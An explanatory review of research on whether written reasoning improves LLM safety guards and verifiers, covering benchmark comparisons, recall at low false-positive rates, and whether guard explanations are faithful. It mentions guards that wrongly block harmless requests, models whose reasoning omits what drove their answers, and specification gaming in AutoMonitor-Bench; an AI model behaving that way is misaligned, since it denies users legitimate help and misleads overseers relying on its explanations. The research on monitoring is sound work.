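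The encoder had the highest score in the table and used about a hundredth of the computation of the reasoning guard. Its lead over Llama doesn't show that reasoning reduces accuracy, because the encoder is a newer and different kind of model, but its score shows that a guard can reach this level on these benchmarks without generating any text. Na also found that the encoder caught far more harmful items than GuardReasoner when false alarms were limited to 1%, and that resampling the reasoning seldom changed a verdict.

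Na trained models both ways only up to 1.24 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that prompting small models to reason did not help them. Na's conclusion extends to three billion parameters, but at that size Na compares GuardReasoner, which scored 82.50, with the encoder, so this is again a comparison of different models.

The test also covers only one way of teaching a guard to reason. GPT-4o wrote all the reasoning after being given the correct answer, and the models trained on it for one pass. GuardReasoner used three passes and added preference training, and its guard scored 0.63 points higher than Na's verdict-only Llama. Better reasoning or longer training might produce a larger gain.

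Most of the test items are also short. The encoder matched the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner even when it read only the first 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. An agent's history of commands and results can be many times longer.

Wrong labels in the benchmarks may also hide differences between guards. Liu and colleagues had three annotators review cases in which GuardReasoner's verdict contradicted the benchmark's label. The annotators could see the guard's explanation. After their corrections, the largest version's F1 for harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The size of this rise is unreliable, because reviewers who see only one guard's apparent mistakes, along with its arguments, will tend to correct in its favour. But if many labels are wrong, two guards that both score about 82 may differ in ways the benchmarks don't show.

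In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of Nvidia checked this on a larger model. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the WildGuardMix dataset, once with reasoning and once without. Average F1 on standard safety benchmarks was 84.1 with reasoning and 83.2 without. The 0.9-point difference is small, but it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of a trained guard, which was usually below half a point.

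### Arguing both the safe and the unsafe reading

For each item in GuardReasoner's training data, GPT-4o was given the verdict and wrote one argument supporting it. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that this teaches a guard to defend a verdict rather than to reach one. Their guard, ARBITER, screens users' prompts by writing the strongest case that a prompt is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful, and then a short comparison of the two. It gives its verdict last and, if it finds the prompt unsafe, also quotes the phrases that make it so.

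For the question about cutting the heads off fish, ARBITER would first generate an argument that the user is cooking, then one that the user wants to hurt animals, and then choose the reading that the words better support. Each argument is limited to 24 tokens and the comparison to 40. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model that becomes the guard also writes the training arguments, without seeing the correct label.

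Islam and colleagues also changed the way the guard learns. Ordinary supervised training averages the error over every token in the output. The verdict is a single word among about a hundred tokens of argument and formatting, so it has little influence on the average. ARBITER's training instead averages the error within each part of the output and then adds the parts:

$$L = L_{\text{verdict}} + L_{\text{phrases}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{winner}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{alignment}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{format}}.$$

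The "winner" is an intermediate word naming the better-supported reading. The alignment term pushes the model's internal representation of the comparison towards that of the correct reading. The exact weights made little difference in the researchers' tests.

They trained each variant separately on three datasets and tested every version on all three, giving nine F1 scores per variant. The table shows averages of those scores, calculated from their results for unsafe prompts.

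| What the guard writes before its verdict | Ordinary training | Training by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3 | Not tested |
| A single line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both readings and a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With ordinary training, reasoning lowered accuracy. Writing a single line of reasoning was less accurate than writing none in all nine tests, and arguing both readings was less accurate in eight. Training by parts reversed this, and the full ARBITER beat the guard without reasoning in eight of the nine tests. Its average lead was 1.6 points.

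It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the reasoning, because Islam and colleagues did not try their new training on a guard that writes no reasoning. That guard could also have benefited, since it outputs formatting and quoted phrases along with its verdict. The results do suggest a further weakness in Na's test, because Na used ordinary training to teach the Llama model to reason. A method that gave the verdict more weight might have produced a better reasoning guard.

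ARBITER scored 89.1 on WildGuardMix, practically the same as GuardReasoner's 89.0, and 82.3 on ToxicChat, where GuardReasoner scored 74.8. Each ARBITER score comes from a separate version trained on data from that benchmark, while GuardReasoner is a single guard trained on a mixture.

Its F1 scores also conceal a large difference in false alarms. On AEGIS2.0, a safety benchmark from Nvidia, the version trained on WildGuardMix reached an F1 of 81.9 but blocked 38% of the safe prompts. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 itself scored 87.2 and blocked 13%, about a third as many.

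Two annotators also reviewed 200 of ARBITER's outputs and found that in about 15%, the final verdict did not match the comparison the guard had just written. Its accuracy therefore cannot come entirely from following its own reasoning.

### Harder checks

Defenders of reasoning guards can reply that the standard benchmarks are too easy, and Na accepts that this may be true. In support, Na cites *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2025), which found that chain-of-thought gives large gains almost only on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Judging whether a short message is harmful is rarely such a task. Na also found that a single number computed from the encoder's representation of a text separated harmful from harmless items well, with a randomly chosen harmful item scoring higher than a harmless one about 93% of the time.

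Some checks do take several steps. A company might allow its agent to delete backups only if a second copy exists, that copy is less than a day old, and nobody has ordered the files kept for a court case. A verifier has to apply each condition to the facts and combine the results. Na expects reasoning to help with rules like this.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested guards on two benchmarks that supply new policies at the time of the check. DynaGuardrail includes general safety rules and more specific policies, such as a ban on financial or tax advice. CoSA sets a context in which the usual rules may not apply, such as a game that permits slurs or legal work that requires graphic descriptions. A guard has to follow the policy it is given even where that policy contradicts its training.

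They also trained a dual-mode guard on a mix of examples, half with reasoning and half without. A marker in the prompt sets the mode, so an operator can switch reasoning on or off without changing the guard.

| Guard | Writes reasoning at the check | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts only | No | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Trained on reasoning | Yes | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
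| Dual-mode, reasoning off | No | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | Yes | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

Reasoning made a clear difference only on CoSA. The guard trained on reasoning scored 6.4 points higher than the one trained on verdicts, and turning on reasoning in the dual-mode guard raised its score by 3.3 points. The dual-mode comparison is cleaner because both rows use the same guard. On DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap with the training data, turning on reasoning lowered the score slightly.

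The length of the reasoning also mattered on CoSA. On the standard benchmarks, a guard trained to write a single sentence of about 15 tokens did as well as one that wrote about 300 tokens, but on CoSA the first scored 83.7 and the second 88.2. This is consistent with unfamiliar rules taking several steps to apply, unlike familiar ones.

The evidence is still limited to one benchmark, CoSA, on which repeated runs of the reasoning guards varied by one or two points. That does not include the variation that retraining them would add. Adding training conversations in which a chatbot must keep to permitted topics also raised one reasoning guard's CoSA score from 86.2 to 90.9. Because the results are F1 scores, they don't show whether reasoning caught more violations or removed false alarms. On CoSA, it could plausibly remove false alarms by helping the guard notice that a policy permits something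 it would normally block.

Agents' actions are hard to check in a different way, since a command may be dangerous only because of what came before it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes how to produce training data for this problem. The method generates a run in which an agent eventually does something unsafe and marks the first unsafe action. It then creates two safe continuations that share the same history up to that point, plus a harmless run that uses the same tools. Every action gets a label and a structured explanation of why it is safe or unsafe.

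Because the history is shared, nothing earlier in the run reveals the answer, and a guard has to judge the action itself. The explanations are only one part of the setup, so to measure their effect, a researcher would have to train a second guard on the same runs with the explanations removed, as Na did for short texts.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested how well 22 models detect other models' misbehaviour, using 3,010 cases. Models that caught more misbehaviour consistently raised more false alarms. Training a monitor improved it on the kinds of misbehaviour it had seen, but did little for more strategic kinds such as specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its task but defeats the purpose. To show that a monitor's reasoning helps with unfamiliar misbehaviour, a study would need to test it on such cases and report both misses and false alarms.

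It is therefore uncertain whether the gain on CoSA extends to agents. It might, because checking a command against a list of conditions resembles applying an unfamiliar policy. But each extra step could also introduce an error.

### Learning from reasons without writing them

The dual-mode results separate the effect of training a guard on reasons from the effect of having it write reasons at each check, which most comparisons of reasoning guards mix together. On the standard benchmarks, the dual-mode guard with reasoning off scored 1.5 points higher than the guard trained only on verdicts, and turning reasoning on added nothing. If the difference is real, the guard benefited from training on reasons but not from writing them during checks.

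ThinkGuard's 2.5-point lead over the copy trained on labels must also have come from how training changed the model. Its training minimises the error on the verdict plus the error on the critique. When it checks an output, however, it writes the critique after the verdict, so the critique can't affect the verdict, and an operator can stop the guard from writing it.

That lead varied across benchmarks. ThinkGuard gained 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix, lost 1.4 on BeaverTails, which supplied its training examples, and hardly changed on the fourth benchmark. There is some sign that its discrimination improved as well as its threshold. The area under its precision–recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, averaged 79.1, compared with 76.8 for the copy.

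Wen and colleagues also trained a version that wrote its critique before its verdict. With 15,000 training examples, this version had an accuracy of 78.1% and an F1 of 81.7 on BeaverTails, compared with 81.2% and 82.3 for the version that gave its verdict first. With 9,000 examples, writing the critique first gave lower accuracy but a slightly higher F1. Neither result suggests that the guard needed to reason before deciding.

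LEG, an earlier guard by Islam and Surdeanu, is trained on a much simpler kind of reason, the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe. LEG is an encoder, so it labels the prompt and marks these phrases without writing an argument. Islam and colleagues report that the larger version trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 87.5 on that benchmark, slightly above ARBITER's 87.2. On WildGuardMix, which neither guard was trained on, LEG scored 79.0 and ARBITER 84.2. ARBITER is a far larger language model, so its better performance on unfamiliar material may come as much from its size and earlier training as from its arguments.

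Training a guard on reasoning may also reduce the number of examples it needs. Sreedhar and colleagues found that a guard trained on reasoning for 5,000 examples did as well on the standard benchmarks as one trained on the full dataset. But Na's encoder, without reasoning, scored 81.4 with a quarter of its training data, only 1.5 points below its score with all of it. The guard may therefore need fewer examples partly because the benchmarks are easy to learn.

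Training a verifier on reasons adds work only during training, whereas having it write reasons slows every check. ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, and a version without reasoning takes 0.07 seconds. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, full reasoning increased the time per check by 171%, and one-sentence reasoning increased it by 35%. They recommend leaving reasoning off in a dual-mode guard while the policy stays the same and switching it on when the policy changes.

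## What reasoning does when false alarms must be rare

On a service that receives a million safe requests a day, a guard with a false-positive rate of 10% wrongly refuses 100,000 of them, and a guard with a rate of 1% wrongly refuses 10,000. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue that guards in real use often have to stay below 1%, because users who are repeatedly refused may leave.

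False alarms also add up when a guard checks one task many times. Suppose an agent needs 20 safe commands to finish a job. If false alarms were independent, a verifier with a 10% false-positive rate would let the job run without interruption only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for a verifier with a 1% rate. Chatbots can have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard that rechecks a reply after every sentence while the user is reading it, so the guard has many chances to stop a long, harmless reply.

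Developers report F1 scores for reasoning guards at the default threshold, where a guard may block far more safe outputs than an operator can accept. These scores don't show how many unsafe outputs the guard would still catch if it could block at most 1% of safe outputs.

### Recall at 1% false positives

To measure recall under such a limit, a tester needs a suspicion score for every test item. With 1,000 safe outputs, a limit of 1% allows the guard to block ten, so the tester places the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score among the safe outputs. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of unsafe outputs that score at or above that threshold. For a threshold $t$,

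$$\text{recall at } 1\% = \max_t \{\text{recall}(t) : \text{false-positive rate}(t) \le 0.01\}.$$

The result depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would change the threshold but not which outputs lie above it, so an operator cannot improve the result by rescaling.

Tied scores can reduce a guard's recall to zero. If 40 of the 1,000 safe outputs score exactly 1, the maximum, no threshold can block ten of them and pass the other 30. To avoid blocking all 40, the guard has to pass every output that scores 1 or lower, which includes all the unsafe ones.

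### Nine guards with reasoning on and off

In a paper first released in October 2025, Chegini and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared nine models with and without reasoning before the verdict. Five were ordinary language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between one and 32 billion parameters. Three had built-in reasoning: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The ninth was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had trained as a guard on GuardReasoner's data, including the written reasoning.

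The nine safety test sets have 8,474 safe items and 5,548 unsafe ones in total. Four contain users' prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and the prompts from WildGuardTest). The other five contain chatbots' replies (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the replies from WildGuardTest).

The researchers turned reasoning on in the ordinary models by asking for it in the prompt, so this tests the effect of requesting an explanation before the verdict. They turned reasoning off in the models with built-in reasoning by inserting an empty thinking section, so that the model went straight to its verdict.

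They read the score from the verdict token, the point at which the model writes "Safe" or "Unsafe". With reasoning off, they added the opening of the answer to the prompt and recorded the probability of each word as the next token. With reasoning on, they let the model finish reasoning, added the same opening and did the same. The score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Unsafe})}{P(\text{Unsafe}) + P(\text{Safe})}.$$

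The table gives averages over the nine sets, weighted by set size. The result with reasoning off comes first. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate.

| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Recall at 1% false positives | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.6% | 0.801 → 0.733 |
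| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% | 0.882 → 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% | 0.876 → 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% | 0.885 → 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 0.879 → 0.882 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% | 0.872 → 0.858 |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% | 0.889 → 0.881 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% | 0.894 → 0.880 |
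| Llama 3 8B, trained as a guard | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% | 0.884 → 0.855 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models but lowered recall at 1% in all nine. The conflict was clearest in the trained guard, whose accuracy rose by almost four points while its recall at 1% fell to about a third of what it had been. If the verifier on the server had those rates and checked ten harmful commands, it would stop four without reasoning and one or two with it.

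Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from where the threshold sits. On OpenAI Moderation, reasoning raised the trained guard's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered the area under the curve from 0.950 to 0.921. The guard ranked the items better without reasoning, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for that ranking, and an operator could have corrected this by moving it.

Two of the prompted models became more lenient when they had to give reasons, the opposite of what GPT-4o did when it reviewed code. At the default threshold, asking Llama 3 8B to reason first lowered its recall from 69.5% to 52.3% and its false-positive rate from 12.9% to 5.3%. Qwen2.5 14B's recall fell from 79.9% to 71.7%, and its false-positive rate from 20.8% to 11.3%. Only Qwen became noticeably better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Its d′, calculated from the researchers' counts, rose from 1.65 to 1.79,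 while Llama's rose from 1.64 to 1.67.

For the averages in the table, Chegini and colleagues measured recall at 1% on each test set separately, whereas an operator usually has one threshold for all traffic. Some sets have only a few hundred items, so one or two safe items determine the threshold. Results for a single set can therefore be erratic, but the drop appears in 71 of the 81 combinations of model and test set.

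### Why wrong verdicts look certain

With reasoning off, a fair share of the trained guard's scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and many of its mistakes had scores in that range. With reasoning on, nearly all its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for items it got wrong. Chegini and colleagues call this polarisation.

When the guard's reasoning wrongly concludes that a safe output is unsafe, that output gets a score among the highest. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging these safe outputs also misses most of the unsafe ones. Scores close to 1 would do no harm if the unsafe outputs still ranked above the safe ones.

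XSTest gives an extreme case. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the trained guard caught 78.2% of the unsafe replies with reasoning off and none with reasoning on. At its default threshold, the guard with reasoning on caught 97.4% of the unsafe replies and blocked 17.9% of the safe ones, a d′ of about 2.9. If the scores for safe and unsafe replies followed bell curves of equal width, a guard with that d′ would catch about 70% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

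To see where the certainty comes from, the researchers stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and read the score it would have given at that point. One harmless prompt from ToxicChat asked for a 60-second YouTube script about making money with AI tools. Llama 3 8B's score started at 9%, dropped to around zero while the model described the request as a creative project, then jumped to 65% as it wrote "However,". The score fell back to about 10% before the model wrote that some people might be vulnerable to scams, and it finished at 99%. Another prompt was only "Hey, I have a query", and the score climbed from 0% to 99% as the model reasoned that a query might lead to a harmful request.

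Averaged over all the safe items that a model wrongly blocked, the score rose steadily through the reasoning and ended close to 1. Some rise is unavoidable because this average includes only items that finished above 0.5, so the final value near 1 is more informative than the rise itself.

This may be partly because each score rests on a single piece of reasoning. Suppose a guard checked the YouTube script many times and argued that it was harmful in 60% of runs and harmless in 40%. Averaging over those runs would give a score of about 0.6. But in any one run, the guard writes one argument and its score follows from that argument, so the score is near 0 or 1 and doesn't reflect the split. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a related effect in judges that grade text, where chain-of-thought concentrates a judge's probability on fewer scores, which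 can make its judgments worse.

Training on reasoning seems to make polarisation worse. Training lowered Llama 3 8B's recall at 1% from 29.5% to 13.8% with reasoning on, but raised it from 31.8% to 40.0% with reasoning off. A likely cause is that the verdict agreed with the preceding argument in every training example, which would teach the guard to be nearly certain of its verdict after writing the argument.

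Na measured a similar gap with different guards. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 44.8% for the encoder LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning guard. Na read the reasoning guard's score from its verdict token and also attributed the gap to polarisation. But the two guards are different kinds of model, so Chegini and colleagues' comparison, which keeps the model the same, is better evidence of what causes the gap.

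Neither test covers a guard that gives its verdict first, whose explanation would come too late to polarise the score.

### Stated confidence and demands for certainty

Some commercial models do not provide token probabilities, but an operator can instead prompt them for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B. The table gives the model's average recall at a 1% false positive rate when prompted for a verdict and a confidence score.

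| Source of the score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the results from stated confidence, but they remained well below those from verdict-token scores with reasoning off. On four of the nine test sets, stated confidence with reasoning gave a recall of zero. The two kinds of score mostly put the items in the same order. Ties probably explain the low recall, since a model that states its confidence tends to reuse a few round numbers, and a tester cannot place a threshold between two items that both got 95.

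The prompt's wording made a large difference here too. With reasoning on, QwQ-32B's verdict-token recall was 8.1% in the main test and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a confidence figure.

Chegini and colleagues then told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure, testing seven levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat with reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. This measure already uses the best threshold for that false-alarm rate, so making the models more cautious about blocking would not raise it by itself. The instruction must have changed how the scores ranked the items, perhaps by making the models less likely to reason their way from a remote possibility of harm to an "unsafe" answer.

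The remedy is partial, as the researchers report that turning reasoning off still gave better results overall. QwQ-32B reached 49.7% on ToxicChat in the main test with reasoning off and no such demand. The researchers also chose the two ToxicChat figures as examples, so the typical gain may be smaller.

Making the model argue both sides helped less. On AegisSafetyTest, Llama 3 8B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 15.9% with ordinary reasoning, about 21% when it had to list reasons for each verdict before choosing, in either order, and 44.0% with reasoning off. This comparison covers one model on one small test set, and the model had no training in weighing the two sides, unlike ARBITER. Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores from the modes with and without reasoning, which combines two checks without improving either one.

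### Where reasoning does better

A 1% limit on false alarms suits a guard whose blocks are final. If a block only prompts the user to confirm a command, the operator may tolerate many more false alarms, and the case against reasoning weakens. The next table shows how Qwen2.5 32B's recall changed as the limit loosened, on the safety sets and on six hallucination detection sets. In hallucination detection, the model reads a question, a source document and an answer, and judges whether the document supports the answer.

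| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Safety, off → on | Hallucination, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
| 3% | 54.4% → 44.9% | 60.0% → 55.8% |
| 5% | 62.5% → 57.8% | 64.1% → 65.4% |
| 15% | 78.1% → 78.1% | 76.9% → 79.5% |

On the safety sets, reasoning at best matched no reasoning, and only at a 15% false-alarm rate. Even at that rate, the other four prompted models did slightly or clearly better without it. The paper's summary that reasoning does better once an operator accepts more false alarms therefore fits hallucination detection much better than safety. In hallucination detection, eight of ten models did better with reasoning at the 15% rate.

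Even at 1%, however, reasoning improved results on some safety sets. Llama 3 8B did slightly better with it on four of the nine, and Qwen2.5 14B's recall on HarmBench rose from 13.2% to 28.9%.

The largest gains came in hallucination detection. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical articles on Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Its false-positive rate at the default threshold was already 2.4%, so few safe answers had high scores. On FinanceBench, where answers depend on figures in company reports, recall at 1% was low with or without reasoning, but reasoning raised recall from 19.0% to 53.4% at 5% and from 29.6% to 92.0% at 15%.

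Comparing a deletion command with records of what has been copied and when can take several steps, as can checking an answer against a company's accounts. Reasoning might therefore improve the recall of the verifier on the server, especially if a false alarm leads only to a request for confirmation. But Chegini and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on short texts that included no agents' commands, and even on FinanceBench, reasoning raised recall only from 10.2% to 15.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

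## Whether the explanation produces the verdict or justifies it

A post-hoc explanation justifies a verdict the verifier has already settled on. Any explanation written after the verdict is post-hoc, and one written before it can be too, if the verifier would have reached the same verdict without explaining.

A post-hoc explanation can still serve as a record to audit, provided it accurately reports why the verifier blocked the output.

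### Plausible, faithful and correct explanations

An explanation is plausible if it reads well and seems to support the verdict, faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict, and correct if its claims about the item are true. Suppose the verifier on the server blocks the command that deletes the "old-backups" folder. Each invented explanation below lacks just one of these properties.

| Explanation | What drove the verdict | The facts | What is missing |
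|---|---|---|---|
| "dup 0 / irrev / blk" | The backup record lists no second copy | No second copy exists | Plausibility |
| "Blocked because no second copy of the backups exists." | The verifier blocks every command that deletes anything | No second copy exists | Faithfulness |
| "Blocked because no second copy of the backups exists." | The verifier misread the record and found no second copy in it | A second copy exists | Correctness |

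The last two explanations are identical, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by reading them. Someone has to inspect the server to find out whether the explanation is correct, and experiment on the verifier to find out whether it is faithful.

The question about cutting the heads off fish shows how an explanation could be faithful but incorrect. Gajcin and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a verdict, and found that "cut off" counted most towards "harmful". If the judge had explained that the user was asking how to do something violent, the explanation would have reflected the words behind the verdict but misdescribed the request.

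Other models can also miss plausible mistakes. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model examined a short program for security flaws. It claimed that if a piece of text contained null characters, the program would reserve too little memory for two copies of the text. The memory is sufficient, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. All three OpenAI models on a jury accepted the analysis even though they had the reference answer, while two human reviewers rejected it.

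Researchers differ on whether reasoning must be correct to be faithful. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) calls reasoning faithful only if its procedure is also correct, whereas the grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allow for reasoning that is flawed but genuine. Measured faithfulness also depends on the method used. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison by Young in which three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

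Current tests of faithfulness go back to two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts and found that models often did not mention these cues when explaining their answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. Researchers have since applied related tests to guards.

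### Writing the reasoning again

Resampling means running a guard several times on the same item, with some randomness, so that it writes different reasoning each time. If the verdict never changes, the particular reasoning seems not to affect it.

Na resampled a reasoning guard for text, took the majority verdict over several runs, and found that the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na repeated the test on a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard that reads images and text. With five runs per item, two runs disagreed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Na concludes from both tests that the reasoning is largely post-hoc.

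The second paper also introduces ResponseGuard, a guard with two billion parameters that gives a probability of harm without writing anything. It averaged an F1 of 77.3 on chatbots' replies, compared with 76.6 for the reasoning guard, and was about 150 times faster. On users' prompts, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because it did better on images. Na notes that the two guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison is not a controlled test of reasoning.

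The rate of disagreement doesn't show how the changes are spread across items. If a guard returns "unsafe" in a share $p$ of its runs on one item, two runs on that item disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

An average of 2.5% could mean that every item has about a 1 in 80 chance of getting the unusual verdict on any run. It could also mean that 95% of items always get the same verdict and the other 5% are equally likely to get either one. In the second case, the reasoning decides the verdict on borderline items, where an operator most needs help.

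A more serious problem is that a stable verdict may still depend on the reasoning. A model that multiplies 47 by 68 in writing may word its working differently each time and always reach 3,196, but it may still need the working to get that answer.

Let $q$ be the share of runs with reasoning in which the verdict differs from the one the guard would give without reasoning. Two runs with reasoning then disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. This is close to zero both when reasoning hardly ever changes the verdict ($q$ close to 0) and when it almost always does ($q$ close to 1), so resampling can't distinguish the two cases.

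Na also reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of the reasoning and whether the verdict was correct. But a guard may write more about difficult items, which it is also more likely to get wrong, and this would hide any benefit of longer reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues used a better test, comparing one-sentence and full reasoning on the same items.

### Reading the verdict from the internal state

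A model represents the text it has processed so far as a long list of numbers, its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, usually with a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the internal state and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If a probe can predict the verdict from the state just before the reasoning begins, the guard may already have settled on it.

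Na trained a probe on a reasoning guard's state at the verdict, then applied it to states from early in the reasoning and midway through it. The probe's confidence that the item was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na takes this as evidence that the guard fixes its verdict before it writes the reasoning.

The earliest reading, however, comes after the guard has written at least part of its reasoning. That text may already say that the request is harmful, and the probe may be detecting that statement. A confidence of 0.67 is also low for a settled verdict, since reasoning guards usually end with a score near 0 or 1. Rather than the verdict, the probe may have found something that stays constant throughout the reasoning, such as a sensitive topic.

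Li and colleagues show that a probe can easily detect what a model has just written. They fed a model its own earlier analyses of program code and trained probes to recognise whether each analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes achieved areas under the curve between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes also had no greater advantage over the text classifiers on the model's own analyses than on another model's.

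Measuring the model's state at the end of the prompt would avoid this problem, but it would show only that the information is available. Na's encoder separates most harmful texts from harmless ones in a single pass, so a language model's state after reading the prompt probably contains similar information, even if the model hasn't reached a verdict.

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the model's internal state. Li and colleagues replaced the part of that state that their probe used to detect an identified vulnerability with its average value. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to randomly chosen parts. The difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051). It suggests that what the probe detected had some influence on the verdict, but Li and colleagues do not treat it as proof that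 the written reasoning was faithful.

### The argument that reasoning adds no information

Na also makes a theoretical argument. Let $X$ be the item, $E$ the explanation and $Y$ the true label, safe or unsafe. The guard writes $E$ from $X$ alone, so $E$ tells nothing more about $Y$ to anyone who already has $X$:

$$I(Y; E \mid X) = 0.$$

The quantity on the left is conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning $E$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who knows $X$.

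This premise is true of a guard that only reads text, but not of a verifier that can look things up while it reasons. If the verifier on the server lists the stored backups before giving its verdict, its explanation contains a fact that was not in the command.

The premise also fails for the reasoning examples used to train GuardReasoner, because GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote them. After training, GuardReasoner has to check new items without the labels.

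Na accepts that reasoning might still help even where the premise is true. The numbers 47 and 68 determine their product, so written working adds no information, but it makes the product much easier to compute. Similarly, a guard might combine the three conditions of a deletion policy more reliably if it writes down whether the command meets each one.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the reasoning does not change the verdict. Na supposes that the guard forms an implicit first verdict from the item alone, writes reasoning to support it, and returns a final verdict that matches the first with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. If so, the reasoning can correct a wrong first verdict on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all items.

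Na uses the 5.08% from resampling as an estimate of $\varepsilon$. But resampling compares final verdicts with one another, whereas $\varepsilon$ concerns the difference between the first verdict and the final one. A guard could overturn its first verdict in the same way on every run, and resampling would show no disagreement.

Reasoning that changes only 5% of verdicts could still have a sizable effect. If a guard's first verdict is wrong on 15% of items and every change is a correction, the reasoning removes a third of the errors.

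### Removing the reasoning from the same guard

Measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the same guard to judge the same items with and without reasoning. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaGuard* while training a guard at the bank Capital One. The guard reads a user's input and a list of policies, then gives a verdict on each policy. In one mode, it first predicts which policies will be hard to apply to the input and reasons only about those.

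Whenever the guard reasoned about a policy during this training, the researchers also had it judge the same input and policy without reasoning, and compared both verdicts with the correct one. The table gives approximate results from the end of training for guards built on two small models.

| Base model | Share of policies it reasoned about | Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict | Reasoning spoiled a right verdict |
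|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 4B | 43% | 20% | 18% |

The last two columns are shares of the verdicts the guard reasoned about. Reasoning therefore changed about 40% of those verdicts for the Gemma guard and 38% for the Nemotron guard, many times the rates Na found by resampling. Most of the changes cancelled out, leaving net gains of about six points for Gemma and two for Nemotron.

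These rates would be lower across all items, because the guard chose to reason about policies it predicted would be hard. Some verdicts would also have changed between any two runs, with or without reasoning. The training also encouraged reasoning that changed the verdict. A right verdict after reasoning earned 1.5 points if the guard was wrong without it, but at most 1 point if the guard was right both times. Turning a right verdict into a wrong one lost 1.25 points. GuardReasoner's training had no such reward, so its reasoning may change fewer verdicts.

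Still, the experiment shows that similar accuracy doesn't mean the reasoning has no effect. The finished Gemma guard averaged an F1 of 89.8 on standard benchmarks with reasoning off and 90.0 with it on. Na found equal scores for Llama with and without reasoning, but corrections and new errors could also have cancelled out there.

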